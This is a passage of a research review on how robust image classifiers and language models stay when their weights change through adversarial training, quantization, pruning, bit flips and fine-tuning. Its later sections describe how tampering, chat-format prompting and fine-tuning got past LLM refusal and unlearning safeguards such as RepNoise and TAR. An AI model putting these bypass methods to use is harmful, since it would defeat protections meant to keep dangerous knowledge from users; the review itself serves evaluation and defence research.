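The evidence conflicts on whether training against weight changes helps. Stutz and colleagues plotted the robust loss of a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and it looked flat along random directions in weight space but very sharp along directions chosen to do damage. Yet the network's measured worst-case rise in robust loss was 2.68, less than half the 6.48 for plain adversarial training.

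Distance may explain part of the conflict. The plots follow each harmful direction out to 2.5% of a layer's length, about 33 times the 0.075% budget. A network can resist tiny changes and still fail abruptly under larger ones. Randomness in training also affects the measurement. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their plain network, its worst-case rise fell from 6.49 to 5.1. The gap between that network and the AWP network is larger than this drop, but the differences between AWP, TRADES and label smoothing are too small to rank them.

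It is more surprising that AWP did not come first. It was the only method in the table that trained directly against worst-case weight changes, yet AutoAugment, label noise and extra unlabelled images all had much smaller worst-case rises. There are at least two possible explanations:

- AWP takes a single step to find its weight change, so the network may learn to resist only the changes that one step can find. Single-step adversarial training on images has a failure of this kind. Wu and colleagues did try more steps, but they measured the effect on robustness to altered images, not to altered weights.
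- The other methods may produce less confident networks. Label noise, for instance, discourages confident answers. Their robust loss would then rise less, even if just as many images changed class.

Measuring robust accuracy instead of robust loss at the perturbed weights would help separate these explanations.

The flatness measures also leave out the batch normalization weights. Sun and colleagues found that these weights were the most sensitive part of an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 when they altered only ten weights at a time. The attack by Yu and colleagues alters batch normalization too. A network with a low worst-case score may therefore still be relatively easy to damage through batch normalization.

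### Better scores and lasting scores

In the notation used for the joint attack, AWP raises $A(\epsilon_x, 0)$, but $A(\epsilon_x, \epsilon_w)$ can stay low. Someone who expects weight changes needs to know $A(\epsilon_x, \epsilon_w)$.

Robust accuracy alone doesn't show how well a network's robustness will hold up under weight changes. The networks trained with label noise and weight clipping had almost the same robust accuracy, at 43.8% and 43.5%, but the worst-case rise in robust loss under weight changes was 0.93 for one and 4.57 for the other.

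Flatness helps a network both do well on new images and resist tampering, but probably not in the same directions. For new images, the network has to tolerate the mismatch between the training and test landscapes. No one chooses that mismatch to do harm, so it is probably closer to a random weight change than to a worst-case one. This would fit the stronger correlation that Stutz and colleagues found for average-case flatness. A network can generalize well despite having a few very steep directions, but a tamperer can pick the worst of them.

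The size of the change also matters. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues trained AWP networks with changes of up to 1% of the length of a layer's weight vector. Yu and colleagues, in their attack on robustness, let every weight move by up to 10%, and even their 2% budget exceeds what AWP prepares a network for. A flipped bit can change a single weight by much more. That may be one reason the AWP network in the low-voltage experiments handled bit errors no better than an ordinary one, although the two networks also differed in architecture.

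AWP may even make some faults more harmful. Wu and colleagues found that it leaves smaller weights in the deeper layers. An error of fixed absolute size is then larger relative to those weights, and a training budget set relative to weight size does not protect against this.

A more direct test would compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with AWP, searching for adversarial parameters in both and measuring robust accuracy at each budget. Dangarikar and Merkel measured robust accuracy after weight changes in their 2026 fault experiments, but on networks with plain adversarial training.

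### Training for weight changes alone

Some training methods aim at weight changes from the start and leave the images unaltered. Sun and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after a harmful weight change $a$ of fixed length $\epsilon$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(w) + \alpha\,L(w+a) \;\approx\; L(w) + \alpha\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2$$

The approximation holds because a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length. The method, which Sun and colleagues call adversarial corruption-resistant training, therefore penalises a steep loss at the current weights. They tested it on ResNet-34 by measuring clean accuracy after weight changes of a given total length.

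| Length of weight change | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, resistant | Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny-ImageNet, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.3% | 96.1% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 71.4% | 87.9% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The training helped against weight changes of moderate length and slightly raised accuracy on the unaltered networks. At a length of 0.5, accuracy collapsed with or without it. It also helped a transformer that translates German into English. After a weight change of length 1, the transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 31.3 with the training and 11.2 without it. The unaltered transformers scored about 35.

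These gains were measured with an absolute budget. Because ResNet-34 uses batch normalization, doubling a convolutional layer's weights doesn't change the network's outputs but halves the gradient for that layer. Training could therefore reduce the penalty partly by making the weights larger, which would improve the scores in the table without making the network more tolerant of relative changes. Repeating the comparison with relative budgets would show how much of the gain is not due to larger weights. A search with many steps would also be a harder test than the single gradient step that Sun and colleagues use to find harmful changes.

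In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai and colleagues use a calculated limit on the damage instead of searching for a harmful change. Their training loss is

$$L(w) \;+\; \lambda \max_{y' \neq y} \eta^{\,y'y}(x) \;+\; \mu \sum_{m} \Big(\|(W^m)^{\top}\|_{1,\infty} + \|W^m\|_{1,\infty}\Big)$$

The term $\eta$ is the most that the permitted weight changes can shift the gap between the scores of a wrong class and the right one. It works like their penalty for joint attacks but assumes that the image is unchanged. The last term penalises large sums of absolute weights in the rows and columns of each layer's matrix, because these sums set an upper limit on how much the layer can amplify an error.

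They tested the result with a 200-step version of PGD on the weights. On MNIST, the best network had about twice the area under its accuracy curve that the standard network had. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network gained some tolerance at a high price:

| Training | No weight change | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.0015 | Limit 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
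| λ = 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| λ = 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
| λ = 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 17.6% |

The second-strongest penalty in this table lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and nearly tripled accuracy at the 0.001 limit. At the 0.0025 limit, three of the four networks had accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Tsai and colleagues also report that under 2-bit quantization, which leaves each weight only four possible values, one of their networks lost a third as much accuracy as the standard network. This suggests that training against worst-case weight changes can also help with rounding. However, a network with a smaller drop can still end up less accurate, especially if the penalty lowered its starting accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10.

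Their case for the norm penalty is weaker. They trained MNIST networks on 1,000 images and attacked the weights with a limit of 0.001. The best network with their norm penalty reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the best one with standard L2 weight decay. The results also seem to vary a lot between runs. Three of their tables include a network with the norm penalty or weight decay switched off, apparently with the same settings, but its accuracy at a limit of 0.002 is 55.1%, 52.9% and 43.5% in the three tables.

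The two groups disagree about whether a direct search helps in training. Tsai and colleagues found that adding their weight attack to training did not help, whereas Sun and colleagues improved clean accuracy under weight changes by training on a perturbed copy of the weights. The size of the perturbation could explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues found that large perturbations in training reduce accuracy, just as large budgets hurt AWP.

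Neither method protects against a weight change that leaves clean accuracy the same, because both train and test on unaltered images. In the classifier with 101 inputs, the spare inputs are zero on clean images, so changing their weights doesn't affect the clean loss. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and corruption-resistant training would never perturb them. But once a spare weight is even slightly above or below zero, PGD changes the matching input from zero. Moving the weight further from zero then increases the robust loss, so the gradient of that loss is not zero. AWP perturbs the images before the weights, so it can train against this kind of weight change.

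## Do robust image classifiers survive compression, fine-tuning and memory faults?

Most people who change a network's weights aren't trying to harm it. They store the weights in fewer bits, remove the ones that seem unimportant or continue the training. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, made several of these changes to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently using PGD for the robust figures:

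| Change to the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.7% | 57.2% |
| rounded to 8 bits | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| pruned | 75.0% | 35.3% |
| rounded, then ordinary fine-tuning | 90.8% | 4.0% |
| pruned, then ordinary fine-tuning | 89.3% | 3.3% |
| rounded, then adversarial fine-tuning | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| pruned, then adversarial fine-tuning | 83.2% | 57.1% |

Anyone who chose among these networks by clean accuracy would pick one of the two with almost no robustness.

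### Rounding to fewer bits

The simplest form of quantization rounds weights to evenly spaced points. If a layer's weights run from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and each gets $b$ bits, the spacing $s$ and the rounded weight $\hat w$ are

$$s = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^b-1}, \qquad \hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, 8-bit quantization rounds them to points 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. A weight of 0.11 is 28.05 steps from zero, so it rounds to 28 steps, or 0.1098, a change of less than 0.2%. With 4 bits, the points are 1/15 apart. The same weight is then 1.65 steps from zero and rounds to 2 steps, or 0.133, which is 21% larger, while a weight of 0.03 rounds to zero.

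Rounding to 4 bits can therefore move small weights further than the 10% that Yu and colleagues allowed in their attack. But rounding doesn't pick the most harmful direction, and it did far less damage in tests by Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. They quantized the weights and intermediate values of an adversarially trained ResNet-20, using a grid with finer steps where values are most common. In separate runs, they started from the same kind of robust network and trained it for 60 epochs while simulating the rounding. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

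| Bits | Rounding only | Ordinary training with rounding | Adversarial training with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 77.1% / 46.4% | 90.9% / 0.0% | 77.5% / 46.3% |
| 8 | 77.0% / 46.6% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 77.4% / 47.4% |
| 6 | 77.0% / 47.7% | 90.3% / 0.1% | 77.6% / 47.6% |
| 4 | 76.2% / 47.8% | 89.0% / 0.1% | 76.2% / 48.5% |

Rounding alone, down to 4 bits, lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did not lower measured robustness. None of the three methods produced a usable network at 2 bits. Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as the number of bits decreases, but in their results for rounding alone it rose by 1.4 points.

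In the middle column, robust accuracy is zero even at 32 bits, so the cause must be the ordinary training, not the rounding. This may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, which Li and colleagues attribute to whether, and at what stage, each study included adversarial training.

*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) found that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy from quantization than others do. On MNIST the gap widened as the number of bits fell, while on CIFAR-10 all three networks compared deteriorated at 1 and 2 bits. Choosing the quantization settings layer by layer recovered much of the lost robustness. The safe number of bits probably depends on the network and the rounding scheme, so good results at 4 bits for one ResNet-20 don't guarantee the same for another network.

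### When rounding hides the weakness

The small rise in robust accuracy at 4 bits could come from gradient masking, because rounding intermediate values leaves PGD without a useful gradient. Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the weights stay fixed while PGD changes the image.

An adapted attack rounds values when it computes the network's output but treats each rounding step as if its slope were 1 when it computes the gradient. The attacker can also make adversarial examples on another network and try them on the quantized one.

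*Defensive Quantization* (2019) compared two attacks to test an earlier claim that quantization improves robustness. It reports results for two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 with 2-bit quantization. The version with a Tanh activation function classified 71.0% of images correctly when the attacker used the network's own gradients, but only 61.6% when the adversarial examples came from a separate VGG-16. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it, so the higher accuracy under the first attack was a sign of gradient masking.

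The other version used ReLU6, a ReLU with outputs capped at 6. As expected, it scored lower against attacks using its own gradients (48.9%) than against the VGG-16 examples (59.4%). It showed no masking, but it was slightly less robust than an unquantized network.

Some ordinarily trained networks also appear to gain robustness when quantized. Li and colleagues found that when attacks could change each input value by at most 1/255, rounding intermediate values to 2 bits raised robustness by 33.47%, compared with 7.31% for rounding the weights. At the usual limit of 8/255, the networks had no useful resistance. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) found that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet withstood small attacks better with fewer bits. However, the quantization method that did well against PGD was vulnerable to AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone is not enough to establish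 a gain.

The 8-bit result from Thorsteinsson and colleagues is less suspicious because clean and robust accuracy both barely changed. Testing the rounded network on the unrounded network's adversarial examples, as well as on new ones, would be a useful check that takes little compute. The two networks compute nearly the same function at 8 bits, so most of the old examples should still fool the rounded one.

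### Pruning by size

Thorsteinsson and colleagues pruned whole filters rather than individual weights. They added up the absolute values of each filter's weights, then deleted the filters with the smallest totals, along with the weights in the next layer that used their outputs. They chose to remove 80%, although an appendix table gives 50% for ResNet-18.

On CIFAR-10 this lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points and robust accuracy by 21.9 points. In the terms used by Zhang and colleagues, the natural error rose by 10.8 points and the boundary error by 11.1. Measuring only clean accuracy would therefore miss about half of the loss in robustness.

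The same pruning lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by only two points, from 88.7% to 86.7%. Both networks had the same architecture and trained for 20 epochs, so they are better matched than most of the networks compared earlier. The result suggests that adversarially trained networks can be more sensitive to pruning. A small convolutional network on FashionMNIST showed the same pattern, though pruning badly damaged both versions, cutting clean accuracy to 33.2% in the ordinarily trained one and 16.7% in the adversarially trained one. Perhaps adversarially trained networks use more of their filters, leaving fewer that can be removed without harm.

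### Pruning with robustness in mind

A small weight may matter a lot for robustness. *HYDRA* (2020) therefore uses the loss on adversarial examples to decide which weights to keep. It gives each weight an importance score, adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower that loss, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The method was designed to improve on pruning by size, which lowered a VGG-16's robust accuracy by 17.6 points when it removed 99% of the weights.

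*S2AP* (2025) applies the idea of flatness to these scores, searching for ones where small changes don't raise the robust loss much, as AWP does for weights. Adding it to existing robust pruning methods raised robust accuracy by up to two percentage points. The tests included the CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet datasets, as well as a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

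These methods may not be much better than pruning by size. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, report that recent systematic benchmarks found only marginal benefits. The choice of weights may matter mainly at extreme pruning levels such as 99%. At lower levels, adversarial training after pruning may repair most of the damage.

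The results from Thorsteinsson and colleagues fit this explanation. Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning brought their pruned robust network back to 57.1% robust accuracy. When they pruned an ordinarily trained network with no robustness and fine-tuned it the same way, it reached 57.0%. Most of the final robustness therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning, not from anything that survived pruning.

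### Networks designed for pruning

Training a network to concentrate its weight in a few filters or directions can make it easier to prune. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this also makes the network less robust, even before pruning.

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals along perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with 100 singular values whose squares add up to 100. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1, and the layer doesn't amplify any change to its input. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5. The layer is then easy to compress because 96 directions contribute nothing, but it multiplies a change along any of the other four by five.

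Barsbey and colleagues derive a general limit on this amplification:

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-t}{1-u}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the singular values. The matrix has $h$ singular values, of which $k$ dominate. The rest account for a share $t$ of the total, and $u$ is the gap between the largest and smallest dominant values, divided by the largest. In the example, $h = 100$, $k = 4$, $\|W\|_F = 10$ and both $t$ and $u$ are zero, so the limit on $\|W\|_2$ is 25, while its true value is 5. A higher limit doesn't prove that the network has become more sensitive, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

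In those experiments, more compressible networks were less robust, including after adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues then removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s. When they removed many filters, the network designed for pruning kept more of its clean and robust accuracy, but it never exceeded the other network's unpruned accuracy.

They also found two changes that reduced the loss of clean and robust accuracy. One lets each layer lose the same share of its total weight, instead of the same share of its filters, so a layer with many important filters keeps more of them. The other discourages large differences in size among the biggest filters during training. Barsbey and colleagues doubt, however, that any such method can remove the conflict completely.

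### Fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning did much more damage than rounding or moderate pruning. It left the ResNet-18 from Thorsteinsson and colleagues with 3% to 4% robust accuracy, and the ResNet-20 from Li and colleagues with almost none. On FashionMNIST, an 8-bit network's robust accuracy fell from 82.8% to 25.7%, but results varied widely between runs. Barsbey and colleagues also found that robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy when they fine-tuned a pruned network.

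Yu and colleagues' attack removed robustness, but they left open whether lowering the clean loss alone would do the same. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the clean loss and, like the attack, raises clean accuracy and leaves almost no robustness. The fine-tuning experiments didn't limit how far the weights could move, so they don't show whether this also happens when each weight can change by at most 10%.

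All of these networks were trained further on their original task. A new task usually requires a new last layer, so there is no earlier robustness score on that task to compare with. The results on the original task give good reason to expect a large loss of robustness if ordinary training updates every layer, but they don't show how large. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet fully studied how fine-tuned models perform across different attacks and datasets.

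*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning on a new task. Robust accuracy at first rose along with clean accuracy, then declined. The early rise is unsurprising, because a network new to a task gets few images right even without an attack. A developer who keeps training until clean accuracy stops improving may therefore pass the most robust version.

The balance between accuracy and robustness also depended on which layers changed. Methods that modify intermediate layers, such as the attention layers of a transformer, balanced the two better than either updating the whole network or linear probing, which trains only a new last layer.

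Freezing layers during fine-tuning can preserve part of a network's robustness because an attacker can't move the frozen layers' outputs any further than before. But the new last layer determines how much those movements change the final score. Suppose an attack can move the frozen layers' output by a distance of at most 0.5 in a two-class task. The score can shift by at most 1 if the last layer's weight vector has length 2, but by up to 3 if ordinary training gives it length 6. The answer changes only if the shift moves the score across the decision boundary.

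Freezing layers during fine-tuning also preserves a network's weaknesses. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original networks were, the less robust they were on the new task.

Continued adversarial training is a more reliable way to keep robustness, at least on the original task. It takes more computation per epoch than ordinary training, but a few epochs may be enough. Thorsteinsson and colleagues needed about 118 minutes for full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and about 10 minutes to fine-tune a compressed network adversarially. Their results on larger networks are harder to interpret because the fully trained networks were not very robust themselves. On CIFAR-10, a fully adversarially trained WideResNet reached only 20.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and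 a vision transformer 13.8%, so a fine-tuned network could match them with little robustness.

Li and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need new adversarial examples. The quantized network starts from robust weights and learns to imitate a robust network. With 8 bits and the full training set, it reached 76.7% clean and 48.2% robust accuracy. With only 1% of the training data, robust accuracy was still 45.7%. The method could suit a developer who has the original robust network but little data or computing time.

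### Flipped bits in memory

Rounding changes every weight slightly, but a memory fault can change a single weight by a large amount. On the 8-bit grid described earlier, flipping a weight's lowest bit changes it by one step (0.004), and flipping its highest bit changes it by 128 steps (about 0.5). In standard 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.11 into about $3.7 \times 10^{37}$.

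*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) showed that flipping a few well-chosen bits can do a lot of harm to a quantized network. Much like the search by Ghavami and colleagues, the attack ranks bits within and across layers, but it is designed only to raise the loss on ordinary images.

Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an ImageNet ResNet-18 reduced its top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct) from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

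An attacker who uses rowhammer can flip bits only in vulnerable memory cells, and each of these cells flips in a particular direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *DeepHammer* (2020) adds this restriction to the search for weight bits to flip. The attack first maps the vulnerable cells in the victim's memory, then skips any weight bit that has no matching cell. The attacker therefore needs detailed knowledge of the hardware as well as the network.

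Random errors also become destructive when there are enough of them. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, apparently with one bit in a thousand flipped, a rate nearly a thousand times higher than 100 flips among 93 million bits. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 14.8% with 32-bit floating-point weights and from 66.9% to 32.6% with an 8-bit fixed-point format, which can't represent such enormous values.

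The proposed defence multiplies the weights by a constant before storing them and divides them by it before use. In a fixed-point format, if a fault changes the stored number by 0.5 and the constant is 4, the weight in use changes by only 0.125. Across four network designs, the defence raised accuracy under faults by about 42 percentage points on average.

These bit-flip results all concern clean accuracy, which only sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. If random errors reduce clean accuracy to 15%, robust accuracy can be at most 15%, but robust accuracy could also fall a lot while clean accuracy barely changes.

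Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (*RESQ*, 2026) studied bit errors and input attacks together. They first trained a ResNet-18 to give similar internal outputs with and without the lowest bits of each pixel value. This is not adversarial training, but it made the network more resistant to a one-step input attack. It also made clean accuracy fall faster under random bit flips.

Next, they froze the layers that seemed most important for robustness and trained the rest with random bit flips. This restored part of the lost fault tolerance and improved resistance to the one-step attack. They do not report a version without frozen layers, so it isn't clear how much the freezing helped. Finally, they quantized the network and stored the most important bits of each weight three times, so a majority vote could correct an error in one copy. With 1% of bits flipped, the finished network had 74.7%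 clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.0% for the original.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Accuracy under PGD rose from 12.7% to 31.0% at an input limit of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. The ordinary network's 12.7% is surprisingly high, since Li and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-20 scored zero at the smaller limit. The PGD attack may have been too weak, or the limit may refer to a different pixel scale.

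Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues also test the two problems separately, measuring clean accuracy with bit errors and robust accuracy without them. The closest evidence on both together comes from Dangarikar and Merkel, who forced weights to zero, and Ghavami and colleagues, who flipped chosen bits. Random bit errors probably do less harm than chosen ones. To find out how much less, researchers would need to damage an adversarially trained network at several error rates and run a new input attack on each damaged copy.

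## Do adversarially trained language models stay robust when their weights change?

Fine-tuning can remove a language model's safeguards, much as it removes an image classifier's robustness. In a 2026 benchmark, tampering made all 21 models, including five that developers had trained to resist attacks, answer harmful requests. Changes that aren't meant as attacks, such as quantization, usually do less damage, and some make a model refuse more often.

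Robustness can mean two things here. A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests is robust if it still refuses when the user tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from models, which they call unlearning, and a model is robust in this sense if no prompt can recover that knowledge.

Researchers usually measure refusal by having a second model grade the replies. One common grader, StrongREJECT, gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a specific and convincing answer. Researchers measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing gives about 25%, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score close to that.

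### Training against prompts, activations and weight changes

The most direct method follows adversarial training for images. It searches for prompts that make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse them. The search is slow because prompts consist of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can't move a token slightly along a gradient.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) gets around this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Split the model into early layers $h$ and later layers $g$. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the training problem is

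$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Activations can change by any small amount, so a search like PGD works again. Every prompt affects the reply through the activations, so this training might also protect against jailbreaks that nobody has thought of. But a jailbreak can move the activations much further than $\epsilon$.

LAT keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a harmful change. Tamper attack resistance (TAR), the method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), prepares a model for later weight changes. To remove knowledge, it first pushes the activations for hazardous text toward random values. It then simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard survives. In outline, it solves

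$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\mathrm{safe}}(a(w))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(w)$$

Here $a(w)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first loss is high if the attack defeats the safeguard, and the second is high if the model loses ordinary abilities. AWP has a similar aim, but it prepares a network for one small step within a fixed budget, while TAR simulates fine-tuning. Both can train only against the weight changes they simulate.

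Representation noising (RepNoise) is also designed to withstand fine-tuning, but it doesn't simulate it. It pushes the activations for harmful questions toward random noise in every layer, so that less information remains for fine-tuning to use in restoring harmful behavior.

### The same models under both kinds of attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 models with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which altered activations, pruned weights or fine-tuned the model. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They applied eight unlearning methods to it, saved the model at eight points during training with each method, and added one published TAR model.

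The table shows the original model and five of the methods, with each method at the point where it best combined unlearning with general ability. RMU and representation rerouting (RR) disrupt the activations for hazardous text. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a test of long answers.

| Method | Biology questions, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
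|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

For four of the eight methods, including RepNoise and RR, the best prompt attack raised the score by only one or two percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 33 to 42 points. Someone who tested RepNoise or RR only with prompts would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

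LAT made almost no difference. With it, the RMU model's score rose by 7 points under prompt attacks and 32 under tampering, compared with 8 and 31 without it. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely hold a conversation, and a model that can't answer questions in general is also unlikely to answer dangerous ones.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine published variants of the same Llama model. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with every request. Tampering defeated the safety training in all eight.

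### Do prompt attacks predict the effect of weight changes?

Across the 65 models, three factors explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. A model that is weak against one attack therefore tends to be weak against related ones. But the most important factor mainly separated malicious fine-tuning from the other attacks. The success of prompt attacks predicted the success of milder tampering, such as pruning, altered activations and fine-tuning on harmless text, better than it predicted the success of malicious fine-tuning.

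These correlations may be less reliable than they look. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they are not independent, and Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores. For the nine refusal models, they found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of their five prompt attacks, although tampering results did correlate with those of a separate attack carried out over several messages.

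Evaluators also want to know whether a weight-space test can bound what prompt tests miss. Let $S(p, w)$ be the harmful score that a model with weights $w$ reaches on prompt $p$. Like PGD on images, a prompt test can miss the worst case, $\max_{p} S(p, w)$. A fine-tuning test measures $S(p_0, w')$, the score on ordinary prompts after the weights have changed to $w'$. This score is not guaranteed to exceed the worst case for the original weights. In practice, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of 65. On the original Llama model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack did slightly better than tampering, at 75% compared with 71%.

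The fine-tuning score is therefore a cautious estimate, not a bound, and it can be too cautious. Fine-tuning can add knowledge the model lacked, so a high score doesn't prove that a suitable prompt would have the same effect. This matters most for models available only through a company's service, because outsiders can't change their weights. Tampering tests still add some information about those models. When Che and colleagues used a few attack results to predict the worst-case success of prompts, adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

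Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. Well-known attacks that don't involve fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test of tamper resistance, because users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

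### How durable were the durable safeguards?

RepNoise and TAR both looked durable in their developers' own tests. RepNoise models still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, and TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the tests on the published models and found that small changes to the tests could reverse the results.

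One such change was the random seed. Qi and colleagues ran three fine-tuning attacks on TAR five times each. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original Llama model's accuracy. An attacker can rerun a failed attack, so the best run matters more than a typical one.

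*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how easily a single run can mislead a comparison between defences. It reports harmful scores for RepNoise and another defence, BECON, after the same attack with three seeds, where lower is better:

| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

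A test with only the first seed would have made RepNoise look much safer. Under a second attack setting, its scores ranged from 9.6 to 46.2, and the two averages were almost equal.

Qi and colleagues also traced part of TAR's apparent strength to something like gradient masking. When an attacker starts fine-tuning a TAR model, the gradients can become enormous, and the resulting updates probably damage the model before it relearns anything. The safeguard then disrupts the attacker's optimization without removing the knowledge. A more stable training run recovered most of that knowledge.

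Qi and colleagues got around an early TAR model's safeguards without changing its weights. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data largely restored the suppressed behaviour in both the RepNoise and TAR models. This is the strongest evidence that training had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it, because the models couldn't have relearned facts from data that didn't include them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn it.

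### Benchmarks from 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data. Five of the models were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with different defences, among them LAT, RR and TAR. The researchers tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, so that the result did not depend on a single setting. They then kept the most harmful result from the configurations that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

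Yu and colleagues set the same threshold for clean accuracy. The threshold matters here because a damaged model may agree to a harmful request but give a useless answer. Without it, the MMLU-Pro score of the most harmful version of one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, the worst StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for every model. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88, compared with 0.87 for CRL, a defence that extends RR, and about 0.76 for TAR. But TAR had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

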